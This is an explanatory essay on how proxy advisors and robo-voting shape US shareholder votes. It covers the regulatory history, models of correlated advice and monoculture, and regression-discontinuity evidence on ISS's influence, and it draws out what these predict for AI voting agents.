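# What decades of proxy advisors and robo-voting predict for AI voting agents

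## How shareholder votes come to be cast by someone else

A share in a US listed company normally carries one vote, and every year the company holds a meeting where shareholders elect directors and vote on a few other matters. Instead of attending, most shareholders vote by proxy, which means that someone else votes at the meeting on their behalf. Professional investors, such as mutual funds and pension funds, do much of the voting, and many of them buy research and recommendations from a specialist firm called a proxy advisor. The two largest are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), founded in 1985, and Glass Lewis, founded in 2003.

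Institutional investors cast most shareholder votes because they own more shares than individuals do and vote a much higher percentage of them. *Proxy Advisory Firms* (Copland, Larcker and Tayan, 2018), a critical report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, cites figures for US public companies in which institutions owned about 70% of the shares and voted 91% of them, while individuals owned the other 30% and voted 29% of them. On those numbers, institutions cast roughly 88% of the votes.

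### What is on the ballot

Most ballot items are routine, such as approving the auditor or electing unopposed directors, who typically get about 94% support. A few decide who controls the company or what becomes of it, such as a merger or an election in which an activist investor runs rival candidates.

Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, US shareholders have also had a "say on pay", an advisory vote on what the company pays its top executives. The result doesn't bind the board, although Copland and colleagues cite research in which companies with low support were more likely to amend their pay plans. Shareholders can put their own proposals on the ballot too. The board usually opposes them, few win a majority, and even those that win are generally requests that the board may decline.

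The proposals that make the news are a small share of those put to a vote. BlackRock's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026) reports that in the year to June 2026, about 49% of the items the asset manager voted on were director elections and other board matters, about 12% concerned executive pay, and less than 1% were shareholder proposals.

### One vote, from saver to meeting

Suppose a saver's retirement money is in an index fund, which holds shares in every company in a stock index. At one of those companies, a shareholder has proposed splitting the jobs of chief executive and board chair.

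Once the saver has chosen the fund, she usually has no say in this vote. The fund owns the company's shares and she owns a piece of the fund, so she doesn't get a ballot. Some managers now offer pass-through voting, which lets a fund's investors pick a voting policy for their part of the shares.

A fund's board has the initial authority to vote the fund's shares, but it rarely decides how to vote them. *Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (2019), issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, cites an industry body for the point that boards typically delegate voting to the fund's investment adviser. This is the company that manages the fund's money, and it is different from a proxy advisor despite the similar name.

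The investment adviser must vote in its clients' best interest. It can employ its own analysts or hire a proxy advisor, whose staff read the company's filings and recommend a vote on each item. The staff follow either a benchmark policy, which is the proxy advisor's standard set of rules, or a custom policy, which the investor writes and which may be detailed or loose.

Glass Lewis's benchmark policy in 2025 favored separating the two jobs. According to FGS Global's *What Ongoing Proxy Advisor Changes Mean for Companies* (2026), clients who defaulted to that policy would automatically vote for a proposal to split them. (Glass Lewis plans to stop offering benchmark recommendations in 2027.) A client with a custom policy might have told the firm to oppose such proposals whenever the company has a strong lead independent director. If the saver's company had one, the same analysts, reading the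 same filing, would recommend that this client vote against the split.

Next comes the voting platform, software that the proxy advisor usually runs as well. Glass Lewis (2020) says clients can have its platform fill in ballots according to their chosen policy, often a custom one, and submit them at a set time. An investor may have thousands of these pre-populated ballots in a season. The client can change any vote before or after it is submitted, until the meeting's deadline. The instruction then passes through the custodian bank that holds the shares, which takes no position on the vote. ISS STOXX's *Proxy Voting Services*, a brochure for the rival ISS platform, advertises links with hundreds of such banks. Egan-Jones, a smaller advisor, gives new clients a letter to send to their custodian confirming the transfer of voting rights.

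With a custom policy, the investment adviser decides in general terms how to vote the saver's shares, probably months before the vote, and the proxy advisor fills in the particulars. With a benchmark policy and automatic submission, the investment adviser decides only to buy the service and not to interfere. This second arrangement, in which an investor mechanically follows the proxy advisor's recommendations, is called robo-voting.

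Glass Lewis rightly emphasizes that investors can override the vote, so they never lose control of it. But the override helps only if someone reviews the vote before it is cast. The SEC (2020) pointed out in a supplement to its guidance that a company may publish a reply to the proxy advisor's recommendation after the system has filled in the ballots but before the deadline. Unless someone at the investment adviser reads the reply and reopens the ballot, the vote goes out unchanged.

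### The arithmetic behind the outsourcing

Few investors could study every vote. BlackRock voted at 16,674 meetings in the year to June 2026, on 154,110 items. Its stewardship team, one of the largest in the industry, has a little over 60 professionals. That comes to some 2,500 items per person per year, or about ten every working day. The team also held 2,642 meetings with companies. Much of the voting falls between mid-April and mid-June, when most large US companies hold their annual meetings.

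BlackRock reports that it follows no proxy advisor's recommendations. It does use outside research: BlackRock's *2026 Global Principles for Benchmark Policies* list third-party research among the things that inform its votes. (The "Benchmark Policies" of that title are BlackRock's own voting rules and have no connection with a proxy advisor's benchmark policy.)

Smaller investors vote on a similar ballot with far fewer staff. In the 2017 season, the average US fund voted on 1,504 items at US-listed companies, and funds together cast more than 7.6 million votes. A fund with three analysts, all hired to pick stocks, will not read 1,504 proposals. The proxy advisor Egan-Jones sells its service from $6,000, a small fraction of one analyst's salary.

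Two firms do most of this business, though their exact share is uncertain. Critics often quote 97%, an estimate that Copland and colleagues attribute to researchers at George Mason University. *Shareholder Engagement* (2026) reports that the estimate came up again at a House subcommittee hearing in April 2025. ISS has said that it cannot confirm the number. *The proxy advisory industry*, Shu's summary of his finance paper, gives a better-documented estimate. Mutual funds must report their votes to the SEC on Form N-PX, and Shu showed that the form's layout and wording reveal which proxy advisor prepared it. He found that ISS held 48% of the assets under advice in 2021 and Glass Lewis held 42%. Those shares cover only mutual funds, but they are high enough that the dispute over 97% hardly matters.

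### How US rules built the demand

Before the 1980s, institutional investors paid little attention to their votes. Then hostile takeovers turned some shareholder votes into fights over who would own a company, and pension funds held many of the deciding shares. According to *Proxy Voting by ERISA Fiduciaries* (2020), this made it important to remind pension fund managers whose interests their votes were meant to serve.

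In February 1988, the Department of Labor wrote to the chairman of the retirement board at Avon Products. In this "Avon letter" the department took the position that managing a pension plan's shares includes voting them, so the manager has a fiduciary duty to vote prudently and in the interest of the plan's members. The Department of Labor's *Interpretive Bulletins Relating to the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974* (1994) restated this position. It added that managers who followed someone else's directions remained responsible for the vote, and that managers had to keep accurate records so that others could check on them. Neither document pushed managers toward proxy advisors in particular, but together they made voting, which had been ignored, a legal obligation that managers had to document.

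The SEC imposed comparable duties on investment advisers in 2003, mainly because it worried about conflicts of interest. An adviser may also run the pension plan of a company whose shares it holds for clients, and it could lose that business by voting against the company's management. *Proxy Voting by Investment Advisers* (2003) required every registered adviser with authority over clients' votes to have written policies for voting in the clients' interest and for handling such conflicts. A companion rule required funds to publish their votes. The commissioners refused to prescribe particular procedures but mentioned some that would be acceptable, such as voting according to a policy fixed in advance, on the recommendations of an independent third party.

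Egan-Jones, a proxy advisor, soon asked whether a research firm could count as "independent" if it also took fees from the companies it wrote about. In *Egan-Jones Proxy Services* (2004), the SEC staff replied that such fees generally would not matter, because the test was independence from the investment adviser. They wrote that advice from a firm that passed this test "may cleanse the vote of the adviser's conflict," but warned that the firm's dealings with companies might create a further conflict, which advisers should look into.

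Examining a proxy firm's conflicts company by company would have been tedious, and ISS, which sold governance advice to companies through a separate division, asked the SEC staff to accept a less demanding check. In *Institutional Shareholder Services, Inc* (2004), four months after the Egan-Jones letter, the staff agreed that an adviser could instead thoroughly review the firm's general procedures for containing conflicts. After that review, an adviser with a conflict of interest could hand its votes to a firm that had a different one.

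The staff withdrew both letters on September 13, 2018, as *SEC No-Action Letters on Investment Adviser Responsibilities in Voting Client Proxies* (2018) reported. The SEC's 2019 guidance returned responsibility to the investment adviser. Outside advice might reduce a conflict of interest, the SEC wrote, but the adviser still had to vote in the client's best interest and disclose the conflict. The commissioners also said an adviser "could" sample the pre-populated votes before they were submitted, consider late information, and examine contested items more closely. This wording left advisers wide discretion over how much checking to do.

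In both 2003 and 2019, the SEC wrote that an investment adviser may refrain from voting when a vote would cost the client more than it is worth. The industry settled on voting everything anyway. Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, a speech he gave as head of the SEC division that oversees investment advisers, called "we will vote all proxies" a near-universal mantra. According to *Investment Advisers* (2026), a report on the speech, advisers tell him they feel compelled to vote on matters they consider unimportant. Daly conceded that the SEC had helped cause this, because advisers came to see proxy advice as a safe harbor, and that it had been slow to react when they began outsourcing ordinary votes as well as those where they had a conflict of interest. The SEC has since confirmed, in its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities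 of Investment Advisers*, that advisers and clients with passive strategies such as index funds may agree not to vote at all.

Daly, a harsh critic of proxy advisors, attributes their rise mostly to regulation, which seems too strong. ISS opened three years before the Avon letter, and Copland and colleagues, also critics of the industry, cite the cost of research as a cause alongside the rules. The rules added a reason for investors to vote on items they did not care about, and some legal comfort for doing so on another firm's advice.

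### Three kinds of AI voting agent

An AI voting agent is an AI system that recommends how someone should vote or votes on their behalf. There are three kinds, which differ in what they are designed to get right.

A policy-applying agent applies an investor's written rules to each company's filings. One example is ProxyBeacon, a product of the voting-technology company Tumelo. *AI and the Future of Proxy Research*, by Tumelo's co-founder Goodwin, describes a system that finds the relevant passages in a filing, tests them against the client's rules and returns "For", "Against" or "Refer", with a citation to the source. A suitable rule would be to oppose any pay rise above a set threshold. Goodwin would not let the system decide alone whether a proposal is "material to the company", because different models give different answers to such questions. He notes that JPMorgan is moving to an in-house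 AI platform for proxy advice.

A value-predicting agent votes for whichever outcome it estimates would make the company worth more. Given a proposed merger, it would read the terms and forecast what the shares would be worth with and without the deal. This works without any investor writing a rule about mergers, but someone has to trust the forecast.

A preference-predicting agent tries to vote as a particular person would. The saver in the index fund might answer twenty questions about pay, climate and boards, and the agent would use her answers to predict how she would vote on splitting the chair and chief executive jobs. The old system has no real counterpart, because nobody in the chain asked for her views.

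A policy-applying agent is wrong when it misreads the filing or the rule, which a person can check against the documents. A value-predicting agent is wrong when its forecast is wrong, which may be hard to establish even years later because no one observes what the shares would have been worth if the vote had gone the other way. Only the person a preference-predicting agent votes for can judge whether it was wrong, and that person may never have thought about the question.

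Critics of proxy advisors complain of herding, conflicts of interest and ballots that nobody reads. How far an AI agent in the same position would share these faults depends on where each one comes from. Some may come from delegation itself, because an owner with a tiny stake in each of several thousand companies has little reason to check how any agent votes. Others may belong to particular firms. ISS, for example, sells advice to the companies whose ballots it analyzes, and an agent without that business would not have that conflict.

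Two firms hold about nine-tenths of the market for voting advice, and it is hard to tell how much of that concentration is due to the firms themselves. A report on a company costs about the same to produce for one client as for a thousand, so larger sellers have an advantage, and investors who want cheap advice may end up relying on the same advice no matter who sells it.

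## What theory says when many voters buy the same advice

Advice can make investors' joint vote less accurate even when it is more accurate than any of the investors who buy it. The explanation starts with the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes by majority on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. If each voter is more likely than not to pick that answer, and the voters make their mistakes independently, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

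### One hundred and one voters and an advisor

If 101 shareholders each have one vote and are each right 60% of the time, the binomial formula gives a 97.9% chance that at least 51 of them, a majority, are right.

Suppose 20 of the shareholders follow a proxy advisor that is right 70% of the time instead of using their own judgment. Those 20 votes are now all right or all wrong together. When the advisor is right, the correct side starts with 20 votes and needs only 31 more from the 81 independent voters, who cast 48.6 correct votes on average, so it almost never loses. When the advisor is wrong, the correct side needs 51 of the 81, which happens about 34% of the time. Overall, the majority is right about 80% of the time (0.70 × 1.00 + 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.80).

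If 40 voters follow the advisor and its recommendation is wrong, the correct side needs 51 of the remaining 61 votes. The chance of that is below one in 10,000, so the majority is almost never right when the advisor is wrong.

| Followers | Majority right if the advisor is right | Majority right if the advisor is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | over 99% | 81% | 94% |
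| 20 | almost 100% | 34% | 80% |
| 40 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 70% |

Each follower's accuracy rose from 60% to 70%, but the majority became less accurate. The followers now tend to be wrong at the same time, so the other votes can no longer cancel out their errors. For 20 voters to follow the advisor without making the majority less accurate, the advisor would have to be right about 97% of the time.

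The effect of shared advice depends on what the followers would have done otherwise. If all 101 shareholders would have guessed, the majority would be right half the time. If 20 of them followed the same advisor instead, that would rise to about 69%. The effect also depends on the size of the group. A majority of five independent voters is right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the advisor alone, while a majority of seven is right 71% of the time.

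### Advice in place of research

The example assumes that some shareholders follow the advisor. *Proxy Advisory Firms: The Economics of Selling Information to Voters* (Malenko and Malenko, 2019) models when shareholders would choose to do so. In the model, a proposal is equally likely to raise or lower the value of a company's shares, and every shareholder wants the higher value. Each can pay for research, which gives a private signal with independent errors, or pay the advisor for a signal that is identical for every buyer, or buy both or neither. The advisor has no conflict of interest and no competitor, and it sets its fee to maximize its profit.

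A shareholder's vote changes the result only if the other votes split evenly. In the model, uninformed shareholders vote at random, so the value of research is the chance of such a tie multiplied by how much more accurate the research is than a coin toss. A tie becomes less likely as the number of shareholders grows, and also as the others become better informed, because informed voters tend to agree. So even without an advisor, some shareholders do research and others stay uninformed.

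A 2016 working version of the paper gives an example with 35 shareholders, each of whom can do research that is right 65% of the time and costs 1.5% of what is at stake per share. Without an advisor, each shareholder does research with a probability of 44.5%, so the majority is right about 79% of the time. An advisor that is right more than 64% of the time sets a fee at which no shareholder does research, but it improves the vote only if it is right more than 92% of the time.

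The gap between 79% and 92% comes from the advisor's pricing. If everyone could get the advice almost for free, it would improve the vote once its accuracy passed 79%. But an advisor with about that accuracy earns the most by charging a higher fee that only about one shareholder in six will pay, and the rest vote at random. If research costs half as much, shareholders do so well on their own that even an advisor that is always right makes the vote worse.

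Lower fees for advice can therefore improve or worsen the vote, depending on the market. They improve it when no investors do their own research, because more of the uninformed then vote with some information. When some investors still do research, lower fees lead them to buy advice instead, and the vote gets worse.

All of this assumes that some investors would do research if they couldn't buy advice. Malenko and Malenko acknowledge that without this assumption no research is lost and the advisor can only help. They defend it by pointing out that an institution that made no effort would face legal risk under the SEC's 2003 rule. The assumption seems reasonable for a large manager facing a contested merger. It seems much less reasonable for a fund with three analysts and 1,504 ballot items, which would probably vote with management if it had no advice.

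### Would sophisticated investors stop buying bad advice?

Defenders of proxy advisors reply that the firms' customers are professionals who can protect their own interests. Malenko and Malenko quote a 2016 US Government Accountability Office report for the view that institutional investors are "sophisticated market participants" who are free to choose how they use advice. Nell Minow, a governance expert, has likewise described buying the advice as a free-market decision.

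Each investor judges the advice by its own benefit. If advice is right 75% of the time and costs the same as research that is right 65% of the time, an investor who expects the others to do no research is correct to buy the advice. In the 35-shareholder example, however, the advice must be right 92% of the time to be good enough for the vote as a whole. If its accuracy is high enough for the investor but too low for the vote, no buyer has a reason to stop, because most of the harm from its purchase falls on other shareholders.

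The reply somewhat weakens the example with 101 voters. Suppose that three shareholders follow the advisor, 97 do their own research, and the last is deciding which to do. Her vote matters only if the other 100 tie, which means 47 of the researchers agree with the advisor and 50 disagree. Given everyone's accuracy, the advisor would then have only a 41% chance of being right. A shareholder who thought this through would not become the fourth follower, let alone the twentieth.

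Malenko and Malenko find a limit of this kind in their model. But even when the number of followers stays within the limit, the vote is worse than it would be without the advisor. The limit disappears once nobody does research, because a tie among followers and guessers is no evidence of whether the advisor is right.

Investors also probably don't think much about ties. Câmara, Matsusaka and Shu (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy and the Market for Voting Advice*, examined 489,657 corporate elections from 2003 to 2018 and found a margin of victory below 5% in only 2.7% of them. The typical margin was 67%. Mediocre advice is good enough for an investor who buys it to fill in ballots or to have a documented reason for each vote.

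### Advice that prompts research

Other economists reach a more favorable conclusion by changing what happens without an advisor. Buechel, Mechtenberg and Wagner (2022), in *When do proxy advisors improve corporate decisions?*, assume that the board has information too and knows at least as much as any single shareholder. (Wagner chaired a non-profit proxy advisor until 2019.)

With no advisor, shareholders in this model do no research. If they all did, then whenever one shareholder's vote broke a tie, the others' signals would cancel out, leaving only her signal and the board's. The board's signal is at least as good as hers, so she should vote with the board whatever her research shows, and she has no reason to pay for that research. Every shareholder reasons the same way, so the company gets whatever the board proposes.

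An advisor can change this if its recommendation arrives early enough. When the advisor agrees with the board, shareholders vote yes. When it disagrees, the two opinions roughly cancel out and a shareholder's own research becomes worth paying for. Buechel and colleagues give an example in which the board is right 75% of the time, the advisor 70% and a shareholder's research 60%. Without an advisor, decisions are right 75% of the time however many shareholders there are. With an advisor, the figure is 85.5% for 21 shareholders and 91.7% for 101. It can't exceed 92.5%, because the board and the advisor are both wrong 7.5% of the time and shareholders do no research when the two agree.

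This works only if the advisor and the board are about equally well informed, meaning that the difference between them, measured in log-odds, is smaller than what one shareholder's research adds. Research isn't worth paying for if the advisor knows far more, or if the board does, since shareholders then side with the board regardless. Research must also be cheap, and shareholders must have time to do it after the recommendation comes out.

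Robo-voting removes the second step. If every ballot in the example automatically followed the advisor's recommendation, decisions would be right 70% of the time, which is worse than always siding with the board. So whether advice adds to research or replaces it depends largely on whether anyone investigates when the advisor and the board disagree.

### Why a seller of advice might slant it

So far we have assumed that the advisor gives its honest opinion. Natural experiments show that ISS's recommendations change votes, so it matters whether a firm that makes its money selling advice would want to be honest. Economists have found two reasons why it might not, even if it does no business with the companies it covers.

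Investors won't pay much for research on a vote that is already decided. Malenko, Malenko and Spatt (2021), in *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice*, distinguish the advisor's detailed report, which only subscribers can read, from its recommendation, which often reaches the public through the press or the side it favors. In their model, the report is accurate because subscribers pay for accuracy, but the recommendation leans toward the side that investors expect to lose.

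Suppose that 90 of every 100 board nominees are good. Shareholders who don't read the advisor's report would support all of them, no election would be close, and hardly anyone would need the report. Now suppose the advisor opposes the ten bad nominees and ten of the good ones. Shareholders who see only "against" know that it is right half the time, so they split, and the election is close. The report is now worth buying, because a shareholder who has read it knows whether the nominee is good and could decide the election.

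The slant disappears if a company has a single shareholder, because the advisor then has no close vote to create and would give nothing away for free. It also disappears when investors already think a proposal is about as likely to be good as bad. The slant remains even if the recommendations are private, as long as some clients subscribe for the voting platform or for legal protection and never read past the recommendation.

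In the model, "for" recommendations are more reliable than "against" ones, and Malenko and colleagues cite a statistical estimate by Blonien and others that shows the same pattern at ISS. The model also implies that a fund that often backs management against its advisor may be correcting for the advisor's slant, although critics tend to read such votes as deference. Banning recommendations could still backfire, because shareholders who don't read reports would go back to supporting management almost every time.

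The second reason is what customers want. In the model of Câmara and colleagues, which grew out of earlier work by Matsusaka and Shu, funds disagree about goals. A fund values a proposal at θ × s + (1 − θ) × r, where s is the social return, r is the financial return and θ is the weight the fund puts on social return. Funds also differ in how much they care about their voting record. A fund that markets itself as socially responsible may care a lot, while a small index fund may hardly care at all.

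An advisor that sells one set of recommendations earns most by aiming at the average θ (the weight put on social returns) of its customers, weighted by how much each cares. If its customers are nine funds with a θ of 0.1 and one fund with a θ of 0.9 that cares nine times as much as each of the others, the weighted average is 0.5. The most profitable advice then gives social returns five times the weight that a majority of the customers, nine of the ten, would vote for.

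Competition doesn't reliably fix this problem. Rival advisors divide up the market and each aims at the average of its own customers, which may leave the fund in the middle with advice that suits it less well than before. The problem goes away only when there are as many advisors as types of customer. In the main model, each advisor sells a single policy. The paper also considers custom advice as an extension.

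These two explanations are hard to tell apart on environmental proposals. Such proposals usually lose, and socially responsible funds usually like them, so both explanations predict too many recommendations in favor. But in an ordinary director election with no social goal at stake, only the incentive to create close votes predicts too many recommendations against the nominee.

### One rule for every company

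Critics also complain that advisors apply the same rule to very different companies. Under one guideline, ISS opposes most directors who sit on more than five public company boards, regardless of their experience or how light their duties are. Malenko and colleagues see such a rule as a convenient way to oppose some good nominees. An advisor can accurately describe a nominee's strengths in its report and still recommend voting against the nominee, because the rule doesn't take those strengths into account.

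Levit and Tsoy (2022), in *A Theory of One-Size-Fits-All Recommendations*, suggest that an advisor may instead give uniform advice to hide a conflict of interest. In their model, an expert publicly advises two parties on whether to adopt a policy. The expert knows how well the policy would suit each party and may privately want one of them to adopt it. Advising only that party to adopt it would look suspicious, so the expert advises both to, which makes the bias harder to detect and the advice more influential. The advice can still be somewhat informative, even when the policy's value to one party is unrelated to its value to the other.

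This works only as long as the parties don't know about the bias. In their online appendix, Levit and Tsoy find that when the parties do know, only the party that the expert has no bias about still follows the advice, and that party gets the best advice the expert can give. If concealment were the main reason for uniform rules, disclosing conflicts should lead advisors to tailor their advice more. Cost is a simpler explanation, since applying one rule to thousands of companies is cheaper than judging each one separately.

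### Letting fund investors choose

Pass-through voting lets fund investors decide for themselves, so it looks like a natural remedy if one set of recommendations can't suit everybody. *Voting Choice* (Malenko and Malenko, 2023) compares three systems: the manager votes all the shares, every investor is required to vote, or each investor chooses between voting and leaving it to the manager. The INDEX Act, a bill in Congress, would come close to the second system for index funds.

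If investors all want the same thing and their information is fixed, the best system lets each investor choose whether to vote or leave the vote to the fund manager. Those who know little leave their votes to the manager, while a pension fund with local knowledge of a company votes its own shares. This uses more information than the manager's vote alone and avoids the uninformed votes that investors would cast if they were all required to vote.

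The result can reverse once investors want different things. Suppose that a proposal will raise or lower the value of an investor's holding by 1, with equal odds, and that the manager judges correctly 80% of the time. The investor has no information about the proposal's effect on value, but its passage is worth an extra x to her for personal reasons, perhaps environmental ones. If her choice alone decided the outcome, she would delegate to the manager when x was below 0.6 and always vote yes when it was above. That is sensible for her, but in a real fund her uninformed vote also affects the other shareholders. Malenko and Malenko call this the information effect. Because of it, too few investors delegate, and they can all be worse off than if the manager had voted all the shares.

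More disagreement doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for choice. If only people with strong views become more extreme, moderates keep delegating their votes, and choice beats leaving every vote to the manager. If moderates develop strong views too, they take back their votes, and the manager's information goes largely unused.

Investors can also delegate too much. An investor's decision to delegate matters only when the vote is close. In a close vote, the investors who vote for themselves must on balance oppose the manager, or the manager's large block would already have won. Delegating therefore tips the result against the majority of those who vote for themselves. If enough investors hold extreme views, even requiring everyone to vote for themselves can work better than letting them choose whether to delegate.

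Even when everyone agrees, delegation can also break down if information costs money. A manager who votes fewer shares has less reason to study the proposals. As her judgment gets worse, more investors take back their votes, and this can continue until nobody delegates and the manager does no research. But when several funds own the company, letting investors in the largest one take back their votes can help, because breaking up its block makes close votes more likely and gives smaller funds a reason to do research.

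Most of the case against choice therefore depends on the manager knowing more than her clients. A manager who robo-votes has little information of her own, so little is lost when clients choose for themselves. Malenko and Malenko also treat picking a policy from a menu as the same as casting one's own vote. But proxy advisors write many of the policies on those menus, so investors who leave their manager may end up following the same few firms, and their errors would then be correlated too.

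### One algorithm, many users

Computer scientists study a problem closely related to the voting models, "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that they will all fail at once when conditions change. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

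In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing its highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for some levels of accuracy, each firm does best by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither used it.

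In outline, the proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or with its own human evaluator. Suppose the firm uses its human evaluator and the rival then switches to one too. The firm does as well as before when it picks first and better when it picks second, because a less accurate rival tends to leave a stronger candidate behind. Two firms with their own human evaluators therefore do better than two firms using the same algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, both firms strictly prefer it, but they are still jointly worse off than if both used human evaluators.

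The theorem needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice on either list must be better on average than the second choice on the same list, which makes an independent ranking valuable to the firm that picks second. Second, that firm must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. The algorithm must also be only moderately better than people, because two firms using a nearly perfect one would hire the two best candidates.

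In this hiring model, everyone who uses the algorithm makes the same errors. Different AI models share only some of their errors, and how many they share has to be measured. The harm also arises differently than in the voting models. Firms compete for candidates, so the second firm to choose suffers because the top candidate on its list has already been hired. Shareholders suffer without competing, because a majority can't correct a mistake that most of its members share. In both settings, though, choosing the better tool makes sense for each user but can be bad for the group.

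Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, extend the hiring model to any number of firms and any number of shared or private sources of advice. They prove that when every firm chooses its source selfishly, the people hired are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement, which they consider reassuring. The guarantee requires each source to be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. It weakens gradually as sources become more biased, and the loss in value can be arbitrarily large if the bias has no limit.

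Their proof also relies on each firm getting its own candidate, so that the total is a sum of separate hires, whereas a shareholder vote has one result for everybody. In the example with 101 voters, 40 followers cut the majority's advantage over a coin toss from 48 percentage points to 20.

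## Natural experiments on how far advice moves votes and companies

If enough investors follow the same advisor, they can make a majority vote less accurate, but their number is hard to measure. Simple comparisons suggest that it is large. In 2010 and 2011, executive pay plans that ISS supported won 93% of the vote on average, and plans that it opposed won 69%. In proxy contests, where rival candidates run against the board's, *Shareholder Engagement* quotes a gap of 73 percentage points in institutional investors' support.

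These gaps don't prove that the advice changed anyone's vote, because ISS and shareholders look at the same companies. If a company's share price halves while its chief executive's pay doubles, analysts at ISS and at a pension fund may independently oppose the pay plan. ISS made this argument in 2012, when it told European regulators that its policies rest on principles many investors share. Investors can also influence ISS, which consults its clients when it writes its guidelines.

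Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch (2013), in *Shareholder Votes and Proxy Advisors*, studied 2011, the first season of mandatory say-on-pay votes. Support was 24.7 percentage points lower where ISS opposed the plan, but they did not determine how much of that gap ISS caused. They calculated that ISS's effect could be as small as 5.7 points if every institution with a stake above 5% ignored ISS and voted on its own research.

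### A cutoff in ISS's guidelines

Malenko and Shen (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, narrowed this range by using a rule that ISS applied in 2010 and 2011. ISS reviewed a company's executive pay in depth if its total shareholder return (the change in share price plus dividends) was below the industry median over both one year and three years. Other companies usually got a favorable recommendation without such a review.

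Companies just below the median are much like those just above it, and chance largely determines which side a company lands on. The median depends on the returns of every other company in the industry group, measured on the last day of a calendar quarter, so a company can't easily manipulate its position. If support for pay plans drops suddenly at the cutoff, the likely reason is that ISS treated the two groups differently. This kind of comparison is called a regression discontinuity.

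Malenko and Shen's main sample had 403 votes at companies within five percentage points of the cutoff. ISS opposed about 10% of pay plans just above the cutoff and 25% just below it, so falling below the cutoff changed the recommendation for only about 15 companies in every 100. The drop in average support therefore understates the effect of a negative recommendation on a company that gets one. Dividing that drop by the rise in the chance of a negative recommendation corrects for this. In Malenko and Shen's graphs, which use a wider band of companies, support falls by about 5 percentage points and the chance of a negative recommendation rises by about 20, so a negative recommendation lowers support by about 5 ÷ 0.20, or 25 points. Their formal estimate for the narrower band is also about 25 points.

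Malenko and Shen checked whether support might have dropped at the cutoff for some other reason, such as investors using the same rule as ISS. They found no drop in director elections at the same companies, where the same investors were voting but ISS did not apply the rule, or in say-on-pay votes in 2012, after ISS had abandoned it. Glass Lewis's recommendations didn't change at the cutoff either, and companies on the two sides had similar executive pay.

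The study's main weakness is its small sample. In the main sample, the F-statistic, which measures how strongly the cutoff predicts ISS's recommendation, is about 4.5, and economists usually want at least 10. Widening the band around the cutoff raises the F-statistic to at least 10 and gives similar estimates, but it includes companies that are less alike. When Malenko and Shen used a test that allows for a weak predictor, the result in the main sample was significant only at the 10% level. The evidence that ISS moved a lot of votes is good, but the estimate of 25 points is much less certain.

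### Which shareholders follow

A negative recommendation reduced support more when a company's institutional shareholders held small stakes or traded often. Malenko and Shen estimate the effect at 41 points where institutional ownership was dispersed and 21 points where a few institutions held large stakes. They also estimate it at 38 points where institutions that trade often or hold many small positions owned more of the stock, and 19 points where they owned less. These results fit the theory that investors with little at stake in a company buy advice instead of doing research. But the subsamples are small, and companies with dispersed owners may differ in other ways.

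Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal (2015), in *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms*, measured how often each company's mutual fund shareholders had sided with ISS when ISS and management disagreed. At companies where this rate was above the median, plans that ISS opposed won 63.5% of the vote, compared with 73.5% at other companies. Individual funds' voting records are better evidence of who follows the advice mechanically.

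All these estimates concern the benchmark policy, which many clients don't use. Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2026) used Glass Lewis client data in *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* and found that about 80% of funds received custom recommendations, which differed from the benchmark on more than 20% of ballots. ISS has said that about 86% of the votes it processed in 2022 were under custom policies. Suppose ISS's benchmark policy supports a pay plan, but a fund's custom policy leads ISS to recommend voting against it. If the fund votes against the plan, a study of benchmark advice counts it as rejecting ISS's recommendation, even though it followed the recommendation it received. The 25-point estimate therefore misses some of ISS's influence, although a client that writes its own rules has more say in the result.

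### Two advisors that often disagree

Glass Lewis's recommendations have a weaker correlation with votes. In the 2011 votes, Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch found 12.9 points less support where Glass Lewis opposed the plan, and 38.3 points less where both advisors did. The combined figure is close to the sum of the separate ones, perhaps because the two firms influence different investors. Glass Lewis's causal effect could be smaller than the correlation, since no cutoff in its rules has allowed a test like Malenko and Shen's.

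ISS and Glass Lewis made the same recommendation on 77% of pay plans, mostly because both supported the uncontroversial ones. Of the plans that at least one opposed, both opposed only 17.9%. Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch attribute part of the disagreement to the advisors' methods. ISS concentrated on companies with poor returns, while Glass Lewis compared pay with several measures of performance and gave the worst 10% of companies an F. Glass Lewis could therefore fail a company that was doing well if its chief executive's pay was high even for that performance. Twenty-seven companies got an F from Glass Lewis for matching pay to performance but a "low concern" rating from ISS, and only 20 got the worst rating from both.

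### Was the advice right?

A natural experiment can show that a recommendation moved votes without showing whether it was correct. Malenko and Shen tentatively infer how informative ISS's advice was by comparing their estimate of its causal effect with the raw gap in support. The two are about the same. If well-informed shareholders had independently spotted the same bad pay plans as ISS, the raw gap should have been larger, because it would also include shareholders who would have voted no anyway.

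Malenko and Shen offer two explanations. Either few shareholders voted on their own research, or many did and their findings were mostly unrelated to ISS's. They consider the second more likely if, as other studies suggest, large long-term shareholders do their own research. In that case, ISS was either looking at different aspects of pay or not providing much information. They also looked at plans that ISS supported. Among these, companies just below the cutoff had passed an in-depth review and companies just above it generally hadn't been given one, yet the two groups got similar shareholder support.

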